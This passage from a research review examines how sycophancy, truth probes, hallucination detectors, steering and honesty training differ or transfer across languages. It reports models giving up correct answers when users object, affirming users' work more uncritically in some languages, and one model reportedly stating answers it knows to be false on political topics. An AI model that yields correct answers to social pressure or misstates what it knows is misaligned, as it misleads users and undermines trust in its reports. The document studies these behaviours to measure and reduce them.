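| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 26 | 19 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
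| GPT-5.4 mini, exams | 25 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 27 | 30 |

Qwen gave up correct answers most often in English, where it was also most accurate, and least often in Japanese, where it was least accurate. The difference is too large to be chance. Llama gave up about half of its correct answers or more in every language. GPT-5.4 mini was much steadier but still gave up more than a fifth on average, although Pokharel and Agrawal describe it as holding firm across the board. When the user flatly told it that it was wrong, it gave up 39 percent on TruthfulQA and 48 percent on the exam questions, compared with 13 to 18 percent for the other objections. On the exam questions, it also gave up correct answers about twice as often in Japanese as in Spanish.

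A correct first answer doesn't prove that the model knew it. If a model either knows the answer or guesses among four options, and its accuracy is $a$, then the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

$$\frac{1 - a}{3a}$$

On the exam questions, Llama's average accuracy was 50 percent, so about a third of its correct answers could be lucky guesses. For GPT-5.4 mini, which averaged 80 percent, the share is about 8 percent. Some of Llama's "true sycophancy" may therefore be the model abandoning a guess. Luck can't explain why Qwen changed fewer answers in Japanese than in English, because by the same formula lucky guesses made up more of its correct answers in Japanese (31 percent) than in English (12 percent).

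Changing an answer can also be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and its users object to 90 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, users would object to 18 wrong ones and 8 correct ones, so an answer that draws an objection has only a 31 percent chance of being right. Pokharel and Agrawal objected to every answer, which made their objections uninformative, but the models could not have detected this. When models changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct 40 to 45 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked one of the three remaining options at random.

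Pokharel and Agrawal also report that, for each model, languages with higher accuracy tended to have higher rates of true sycophancy, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.83. These correlations cover only six languages, and some can't be reproduced from the published rates. When recalculated, the correlation for GPT-5.4 mini on exam questions is −0.15 instead of 0.83, and those for Llama fall from about 0.8 to 0.6 on TruthfulQA and 0.4 on exams. The evidence for a general rule is weak, although the pattern in Qwen is clear.

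Asking the models to reason before giving their final answer helped more than telling them to resist pressure. Brief reasoning in English cut the rate of true sycophancy by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model and the questions. Reasoning in the language of the question cut it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning rather than from the use of English. An instruction not to change an answer just because someone disagrees helped Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini but had little effect on Llama.

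These results don't directly contradict those of Shah and colleagues, whose high-resource group includes all six of these languages. The tests also demand different behaviour, since a model has to disagree or refuse in the fixed-reply test but only has to repeat itself in the pressure test. If models learned to refuse and to give way mainly from English examples, and only part of each habit carried over to other languages, they would do both less often in those languages.

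### Opinions put to three commercial models

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, attributed each one to a friend of the user, and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o translated the prompts and classified the answers as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

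| Answers that agree (%, calculated) | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 45 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 36 | 43 | 43 | 2 | 35 |

Agreement varied widely between the six languages, even though all of them have plenty of text. Claude and GPT agreed most in Arabic, and Gemini agreed most in French and Chinese. For 118 of the opinions, GPT agreed in only one language, which was Arabic in 74 cases.

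It is doubtful whether this is sycophancy. The opinion belongs to a friend, so the model can disagree without contradicting the user. Most people would also share some of the opinions, such as that men and women should have equal rights. Aldahlawi and colleagues found that the opinions the models agreed with only in Arabic were mainly anti-feminist and anti-abortion, and suggest that the models reproduce conservative views common in Arabic training text. A model that does so is expressing a different opinion in Arabic, not necessarily deferring to anyone. Asking about each opinion and its opposite in the same language would separate the two explanations, since a sycophantic model would agree with both.

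Differences in the prompts may explain part of the variation. GPT disagreed with 66 opinions in French but with none in Arabic or Spanish, whereas Claude disagreed with 118 in Spanish. In the published example, the Spanish prompt leaves out the question about the model's stance, which the other five versions include. If all the Spanish prompts leave it out, the Spanish results aren't comparable with the rest. Human reviewers checked the automatic classification only in English and Arabic, and agreed with it on all 100 sampled answers.

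### Deference and candour in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages used most on Claude.ai. The sample included only subjective tasks, such as advice on a new job, and drew equally on the models Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A program based on Claude recorded which of 339 values each reply expressed. The researchers then used statistics to find groups of values that tended to occur together, and placed each conversation on four scales.

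One scale runs from deference, which means accommodating and respecting the user's preferences, to caution about risks. After Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Claude's behaviour varied more between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. It more often affirmed people's ideas and work in Hindi and Arabic, and more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence in English and Russian. On a scale from candour to getting things done, Claude showed the most candour in Dutch, for example by admitting its own errors, and the most focus on results in Indonesian.

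This partly matches the opinion test, where the much older Claude 3.5 Haiku also agreed with users most in Arabic and least in English. But deference on Anthropic's scale differs from sycophancy, because a reply that follows the user's preferred format counts as accommodating, and subjective tasks have no correct answer for the model to give up. Candour on this scale is also only partly related to honesty, because a reply that dwells on uncertainty counts as candid even if the model's internal estimate is quite certain.

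The four scales together capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. Sonnet 4.6 both assigned the labels and wrote some of the replies, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out. Such labelling is hard for models. In *BenSyc*, Noshin, Dip and colleagues (2026) had more than 15 models sort replies to Bengali Reddit posts into five levels, from dismissing the poster to inflaming the situation, and the best F1 score was 62 out of 100.

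Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, but also that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms. In its example, two people submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. If Claude lists the same weaknesses in both languages but phrases them more kindly in Hindi, only the tone differs. If it notices a serious weakness but leaves it out in Hindi, the Hindi reader gets a less honest assessment. Researchers could find out which happens by submitting the same plans in both languages and comparing the weaknesses Claude names.

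## Whether languages share an internal signal of truth

If a model points out a flaw in a plan in Russian but omits it in Hindi, researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether it detected the flaw in both languages. They therefore look for signs of truth in the model's activations, usually with a probe. If a probe trained on English also works in Hindi, the two languages probably share some of the signal it detects. Studies have found anything from good transfer to almost none, partly because their probes detect different things.

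### How a truth probe works

Training a probe requires sentences that researchers already know to be true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", with 1,116 for training and 478 for testing, half of them false. They ran each sentence through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. At each layer, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. A linear probe subtracts the training average $\mu$, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

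$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ so that its output is high for true sentences and low for false ones, but leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because moving the activations along it makes the probe more likely to classify a sentence as true.

To test the probe in another language, researchers keep the English $w$ and $\mu$ and apply them to translated sentences. The probe can then fail in two ways. In this invented example, it classifies a sentence as true if its score, $w \cdot (h - \mu)$, is above zero:

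| | Scores of true sentences | Scores of false sentences | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2, 1 | −1, −2 | 100% | 100% |
| Khmer, all scores shifted | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Khmer, scores unrelated to truth | 2, −2 | 1, −1 | 50% | 50% |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy but different AUROC. In the second row, the probe still ranks every true sentence above every false one, so subtracting 3 from each score would correct its errors. No such correction would help in the third row.

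A probe can also do well on its own test without detecting truth. In layers 4 to 10, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained was right about almost all sentences like "Paris is in France" and wrong about almost all negated ones like "Paris is not in Australia". It seems to have detected whether the city and country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and trained new probes, the truth directions for simple facts were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. So a probe may fail in Hindi for reasons that would also affect it in English.

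### False premises in eight languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a question goes beyond what a model can answer. Their main dataset pairs questions like "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" with versions that have a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?". Each question comes in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. They also built datasets of questions about real and invented entities and of true and false statements.

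A separate probe was trained for each language at each layer and tested in all eight languages. In Qwen 2.5 7B, transfer between languages was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. At layer 19, the English probe was 89 percent accurate in English and 79 percent in Khmer, where every other language's probe was least accurate. Probes trained on Khmer worked about equally well in all eight languages. In both Qwen and Llama models, transfer was poor in the first layers, peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and then declined towards the end.

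Xiao and colleagues then aligned the activations of different languages without retraining the probes. The simpler method, mean shifting, adds the difference between the two languages' average activations to each Khmer activation $x$:

$$x' = x + (\mu_{\text{English}} - \mu_{\text{Khmer}})$$

The other method fits a matrix $W$ that turns the Khmer activations for a set of questions, $X_{\text{Khmer}}$, into the English activations for the same questions:

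$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_{\text{English}} - X_{\text{Khmer}} W \rVert^2$$

Neither method needs Khmer questions labelled as having true or false premises. Mean shifting closed much of the gap between languages, and the matrix closed nearly all of it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the best result for Khmer was 88 percent, from a Malay probe with aligned activations, and the best for Lao was 87 percent, from a Thai probe. These figures are probably slightly high because each is the best of many combinations of layer and probe language.

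The 79 percent accuracy without alignment is a better measure of what English and Khmer already share than the success of the matrix. The matrix is fitted on translated pairs to predict English activations from Khmer ones. Its success shows that the Khmer activations contain enough information for that prediction, but they could still represent a false premise differently from the English activations.

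Training models to translate questions also raised probe accuracy, even though the examples contained no answers. After training on Khmer-to-English translation, Qwen 2.5 7B's average probe accuracy at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on Lao–English or Khmer–Thai pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 percent. But better probe accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more honest.

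The models often failed to act on the signal. When a question had a false premise, Qwen 2.5 7B handled it correctly 31 percent of the time in English, 20 percent in Vietnamese, 8 percent in Khmer and less than 1 percent in Lao. With a hint that the premise might be false, these figures rose to 42, 44, 12 and 2 percent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models may underuse what they represent internally. But this test contained only questions with false premises, so a model that rejected every premise after the hint would also have improved. Giving the same hint with questions whose premises are true would show whether the model can tell true premises from false ones.

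### Detecting a model's own mistakes

A model can correctly identify that OpenAI released ChatGPT and still get the date wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested detectors on this kind of error in answers from four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, covered capitals, countries and official languages. The study also used exam questions in every language except Urdu.

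The main detector is a small neural network that reads activations from the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. The researchers trained it on the test language, on English alone, or on all the languages together. The table shows results averaged over the four models for questions about capitals, using the version of the detector that reads the output of the model's attention mechanism.

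| AUROC (%) | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same language | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Trained on English only (calculated) | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| Trained on all languages | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |

The English detector scored 80 percent in English but close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Its score was also about 18 points lower in German, which the models handle well, so a lack of training text is unlikely to be the only cause of the drops.

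Training on data pooled across languages recovered most of the lost performance, but this doesn't show that the languages share a signal of truth. The pooled data included examples from every test language, and a network can learn a different rule for each. Pooling helped less on exam questions. In science subjects, the average AUROC in Bengali was about 62 percent with English training and 64 percent with pooled training.

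The study's main conclusion is that detectors trained and tested in the same language lose much less performance in low-resource languages than the models themselves do. For questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 64 percent lower in Bengali than in English, while the AUROC of a detector that reads another set of activations was only 6 percent lower. These percentages are hard to compare, because guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent but almost no correct capitals. The detector lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing, which still supports the conclusion. The conclusion doesn't hold for humanities exams, where both the detector and the models lost nearly 60 percent of their advantage over guessing in Bengali.

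### English and Arabic

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found that the result also depends on the model. They asked six models 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic and had GPT-4o mark the answers. Their detector uses token probabilities and measures of how much activations and attention change from layer to layer.

| AUROC (%) | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
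|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67 | 78 | 78 | 66 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 76 | 73 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 71 | 67 | 60 |
| Ministral 8B | 72 | 79 | 63 | 66 |
| ALLaM 7B | 70 | 65 | 51 | 57 |
| SILMA 9B | 70 | 79 | 43 | 44 |

The first language in each column heading is the training language. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English worked as well in Arabic as one trained on Arabic. For SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, detectors worked well in the language they were trained on but did worse than guessing in the other. Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer for most models and suggest that models trained on many languages align English and Arabic better.

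With only 193 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between Phi-4-mini and SILMA is much larger. The researchers rescaled each feature separately in each language because token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic. This rescaling is a form of alignment, so the scores don't show how well an uncorrected English detector would work.

### From French to Amharic

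*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reported much higher scores with a more complex detector. The detector summarises the activations at 32 layers, for example by their size and spread, and combines six classifiers. On translated questions and answers from the HaluEval dataset, its AUROC with Mistral 7B was 98 percent in English, 96 in French, 89 in Bengali and 79 in Amharic, where the best competing method scored 62.

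These figures may not measure transfer between languages. Alvi and colleagues describe the results as cross-lingual generalisation without language-specific fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether they trained the detector on English alone or also on the translations. If they used English alone, the decline towards Amharic could reflect a signal that the two languages only partly share. If they also used the translations, the signal could be weak in Amharic itself.

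The answers came from the datasets, not from the model under study. In the second dataset, TriviaQA, the correct answers are reference answers and the false ones were generated by Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A detector could score well there by recognising the style of generated text, much as simple surface features can separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA. This could inflate the AUROC of 98 percent in English, and translation might preserve many of these cues.

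### Why the studies disagree

The four studies used different activations and different definitions of an error.

| | What the probe or detector reads | What the label describes | English training, other test languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Each layer, at the end of the question | Whether the premise is true | 79% accuracy in Khmer |
| *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* | The final layer, at the start of the answer | Whether the model's answer is correct | AUROC of 52 to 62% on capitals |
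| Alansari and colleagues | Changes between layers, averaged over the answer | Whether the model's answer is correct | AUROC of 43 to 78% in Arabic |
| Alvi and colleagues | Summaries of 32 layers, for a supplied answer | Whether the supplied answer is correct | Unclear |

Layer choice could explain much of the difference between the first two results. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer was best in the middle or upper-middle layers and worse near the end, where models prepare their output in a particular language. The January 2026 study tested only the final layer, because earlier work had found other layers no better for detecting errors. But a layer that works well enough for detection within English may still be poor for transfer. Both results would therefore fit a signal that languages share in the middle layers but encode differently near the end.

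A false premise is false in every language, so a question and its translation always have the same label, but a model's answer can be right in one language and wrong in another. For example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A detector trained on English may learn signs that the model has stored facts about the county. If those signs also appear in Hindi but the model fails to retrieve the name, the detector will accept a wrong answer. The labels are also noisier outside English, because the automatic marking agreed with human judgement more than 95 percent of the time in English and more than 88 percent in the other languages.

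The choice of languages explains less. In one study, a probe trained on English kept most of its accuracy in Khmer, while in another, a detector trained on English lost much of its ability in German, even though German has far more training text. Researchers could separate the remaining causes by training linear probes on the middle layers, using the models' own correct and incorrect answers as labels, and testing them in German and Khmer with and without mean shifting.

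### Recall or truth

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting whether the model recalled something about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in English. In one of its examples, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is wrong, because Obama was born in Honolulu, but it draws on a real association, his strong ties to Chicago. A model that gives a birthplace for someone it has no information about is guessing.

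To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person or thing in the question and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. An error counted as "associated" if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated.

| AUROC for telling errors from correct answers (%) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
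|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe on the last token | 93 | 69 |
| Llama, probe on the subject | 91 | 65 |
| Llama, probe on attention | 92 | 58 |
| Mistral, probe on the last token | 92 | 63 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth. This result is partly due to how associated errors are defined, as errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But the researchers also disturbed other parts of the network and found the same similarity between associated errors and correct answers. The probes still did better than guessing on associated errors, so the activations contain some information about correctness.

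Training Llama to decline questions had the same weakness. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors. It declined about the same share (29.5 percent) of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33 percent of the questions that had led to them.

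This result limits what one can conclude from transfer between languages. Suppose an English probe accepts "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace in both English and Swahili. The probe has transferred perfectly, but the languages share a sign of recall, which a correct answer would also produce. The same problem could hide some of the errors that differ between languages. For example, LLaMA2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese about Canada's capital. Toronto is strongly associated with Canada, so a probe might accept the answer.

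A recall probe can still provide evidence about honesty. If it detects no recall and the model states its answer as certain, the model has probably failed to convey its uncertainty. But if the probe accepts a false answer, researchers can't tell whether the model made an honest mistake. Recall would also be strong when a model retrieves the right answer and deliberately states another, as Qwen3 reportedly does in Chinese on some political topics, so the probe wouldn't reliably detect this.

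The objection applies less clearly to probes that judge supplied sentences. In the middle layers, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained correctly classified "Paris is not in Australia" as true. Paris and Australia have little to do with each other, so the probe had to detect more than an association. Testing a probe trained on English with negated sentences in Hindi or Khmer would give much better evidence of a shared signal of truth.

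### Steering answers towards another language

Researchers can also test whether changing a model's activations changes its answers. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as those about the nationality of someone with two passports, have several defensible answers. Manev therefore sampled each question repeatedly and compared the distributions of answers, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

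The simplest method was a persona prompt, which told the model to take the perspective of someone from a group that speaks the target language. The second method added a vector to the model's activations while it answered. To compute such a vector $v$, researchers collect $n$ pairs of answers, one typical of the target language and one typical of English, and average the difference between their activations at a layer:

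$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{\text{target}} - h_i^{\text{English}}\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. Manev tried all 48 layers and 15 multipliers to find the best settings for each language. The third method trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to favor the target-language answers.

The table shows the distance between the model's English answers and its answers in each target language, on test questions where the two had differed. It uses the version of the experiment with the clearest results.

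| Distance (lower is closer) | Bulgarian | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Persona prompt | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Activation vector | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Adapter trained on factual answers | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All three methods brought the answers closer, and the changes were statistically significant in Bulgarian and German but not in Spanish. Manev concludes that differences between languages depend partly on which stored answer the model selects. The success of the persona prompt supports this, since the prompt supplies no new facts. The activation vectors are weaker evidence on whether languages share a signal of truth, because Manev computed them from English prompts and they represent a preference for certain answers rather than truth.

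The activation vectors also had the worst side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one setting of the Bulgarian vector made 182 results worse and 36 better by the study's measures. The Spanish vector made 234 worse and 58 better. The persona prompt and the adapters barely changed results on these facts.

The persona prompt had a different side effect. Manev also gave the model 150 everyday scenarios in English, each with a choice between an option typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. The prompt raised the share of target-culture choices from 33 to 86 percent, while the vectors and the adapters left it at about 33. Manev counts this as successful generalisation, but a user who only wants a factual answer in English would not want the change of perspective.

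All these gains are in consistency, and Manev's main measure doesn't record whether an answer is correct. If the model gets a fact right in English but wrong in Bulgarian, successful steering would replace the correct answer with the wrong one and still count as an improvement.

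## What carries over from English-only training

Training changes a model's weights, whereas steering affects its answers only while it is being applied. Most honesty training is in English. If it also makes a model more honest in Swahili, developers don't need Swahili examples, which are scarce and expensive.

### The transfer ratio

A simple measure of how much carries over is the gain in the target language $L$ divided by the gain in English:

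$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{after}_L - \text{before}_L}{\text{after}_{\text{English}} - \text{before}_{\text{English}}}$$

If English training raises a score by 20 points in English and 5 points in Swahili, the ratio is 25 percent. If it lowers the Swahili score, the ratio is negative. The transfer score in ECLeKTic is a different measure, which concerns facts a model has already learned.

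The ratio means little without the starting levels. In this invented example, two models have the same ratio:

| | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, both models | 50% | 70% | 20 | | 40% |
| Swahili, weak start | 20% | 25% | 5 | 25% | 6% |
| Swahili, strong start | 90% | 95% | 5 | 25% | 50% |

The model that started weak still gets most Swahili questions wrong, while the one that started strong had little room to improve. The ratio is also unreliable when the English gain is small, because a chance difference of a point or two can double or halve the ratio.

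On TruthfulQA, the estimated gains from post-training give ratios of about 108 percent for Spanish and 56 percent for Basque. These ratios don't isolate the effect of English training, because the developers may have also used other languages.

### What honesty training consists of

*R-Tuning* (2023) taught three Llama-type models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to say when they do not know something. In the main version, each training example contains an answer and a statement of how certain it is. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches the model to reply "I do not know the answer" or to say that the answer is impossible to know. Models trained with this variant declined to answer almost all unanswerable questions, whereas models without this training seldom declined.

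Cheang and colleagues used similar data for the refusal training covered in the previous section. They took 1,000 questions that the model guessed wrongly and paired them with ten wordings of a refusal. They then added 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly, with the answers unchanged, since a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. Such data has to match which questions a particular model can answer in each language, because it may answer a question correctly in English but not in Swahili.

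Developers can also use rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The penalty led to more hallucination, the bonus led to too much abstention, and zero gave the best balance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point and abstaining earns $a$, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile when

$$p - (1 - p) > a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1 + a}{2}$$

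Under these assumptions, the three rewards teach the model to answer when it is more than 25, 50 or 75 percent sure.

Training data meant to reduce sycophancy contains conversations in which the user states a false opinion or objects to a correct answer, and the example reply keeps to the facts. It also needs conversations in which the user is right, or the model may learn to hold its position whenever a user disagrees.

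Honesty training can be fragile even within one language. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from examples carries over poorly to new subject areas and that later fine-tuning can weaken it.

### Direct tests in other languages

No published study appears to have trained a model on "I don't know" examples in English alone and then measured how well it abstains in other languages. Wen and colleagues listed multilingual abstention as an open problem in 2024. A similar test for sycophancy also seems to be missing. Pokharel and Agrawal tried to reduce sycophancy only through prompting. Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy in languages with little text, but they tested existing models without training them further. FaMSS and PolyFact, covered in the next section, train on several languages rather than English alone.

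The test would not be hard to run. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on R-Tuning's examples in English and another on the same questions with ordinary answers. In each language, they would then measure how often each copy declined questions the original model could answer and questions it couldn't.

The closest experiment concerns calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary instruction tuning made models poorly calibrated in low-resource languages absent from the tuning data. This could happen if tuning raised the models' confidence in every language but their accuracy in only some. The tuning examples did not teach honesty, so this result, like everything else in this section, is only indirect evidence about what "I don't know" examples would do.

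Training against hallucinated translations had a better outcome. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) applied it to a translation model, ALMA-7B-R, and tested translation from English into French, Italian and Spanish, which the training did not cover. The share of hallucinated translations fell from 0.273 to 0.03 percent, with almost no loss of quality. These three languages are closely related and have plenty of text. The model can also work from the source sentence, which makes the task easier in one respect than answering "I don't know", where a model has to assess its own memory.

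### English preferences as a guide for other languages

Much more research exists on whether English preferences for helpful answers carry over. Developers often turn such preferences into a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. They train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer $y_w$ scores higher than the rejected one $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

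They can then train a chatbot to write high-scoring answers, or have it write several answers and keep the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used each one to improve summaries in the other five languages, and repeated the experiment with conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. A judge compared the new outputs with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. When the reward model chose the best of several candidate summaries (best-of-n) and Google's PaLM 2 was the judge, the win rate averaged 58.8 percent over all 30 pairs of different languages. Human judges covered fewer pairs and, in the best case, preferred the improved model more than 70 percent of the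 time. English was most often the best language for training the reward model.

A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can learn to exploit quirks of a reward model in its own language, such as high scores for certain words, but seldom produces the words that a reward model from another language scores highly.

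In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared English preferences with translated ones. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into four languages, trained a separate reward model on each version, and measured how often each model gave the better of two answers the higher score.

| Correct choices (%) | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
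|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, translated preferences | 75.0 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English preferences | 79.3 | 79.0 | 71.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, translated preferences | 75.5 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, English preferences | 78.1 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

The English reward models scored highest in every language, but their largest gains came from reasoning questions, which include code and maths. Without those questions, they would be 2 to 3 points behind in Chinese and lead by less in the other languages. Translation may have damaged this part of the data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on Hindi in which standard machine translation corrupted code and formulas.

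Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to choose training answers for Qwen 2.5 7B in each language. With the English reward model, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English reward model did better than the translated one in three languages and equally well in Chinese.

None of these results come from strictly English-only training. English preferences were used to score the answers, but the chatbots produced those answers in the target language during training. In the summary experiments, they had also been trained on example summaries in that language. When Wu and colleagues replaced these with translated examples, quality fell substantially, partly because the translated texts were of a different kind.

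Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, did without a separate reward model. They started from a Llama 3 8B model that had learned English preferences through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Comparing the probability of an answer after DPO, $p_{\text{after}}$, with its probability before, $p_{\text{before}}$, gives an implicit reward:

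$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The researchers paired each answer with the English version of its prompt, scored it by how much more probable DPO had made it, and subtracted a penalty for length. They then trained the model on the best and worst answers. After two rounds, its win rate had improved by an average of 12.7 percent, or 6 percent after a correction for longer answers.

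The step of swapping in the English prompt turned out to be important. GPT-4o checked how often the implicit reward picked the better of two answers, with 100 pairs per language:

| Reward agrees with GPT-4o (%) | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the answer's language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| Prompt in English | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |

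When the prompt was in the same language as the answer, the reward's accuracy averaged 6 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with 21 points above it in English. Measured from that baseline, the transfer ratio was about 29 percent, and it rose to about 70 percent when the prompt was in English. With only 100 pairs, 56 percent is hard to distinguish from chance, so preferences learned in English may barely have carried over to Spanish until the prompt was given in English.

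Later work still relies on English preferences. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks English and target-language answers together, so it needs parallel preference pairs in both languages.

### Training models to refuse harmful requests

The best evidence from a comparison that controls the language of the training data is about refusals. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) collected harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that initially answered most such requests.

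They tried four sets of training data, then tested each model on 1,400 new requests per language. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer. The high-resource group contains English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group contains Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, though all six have far more text than Yoruba or Swahili.

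| Harmful answers (%) | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| High-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

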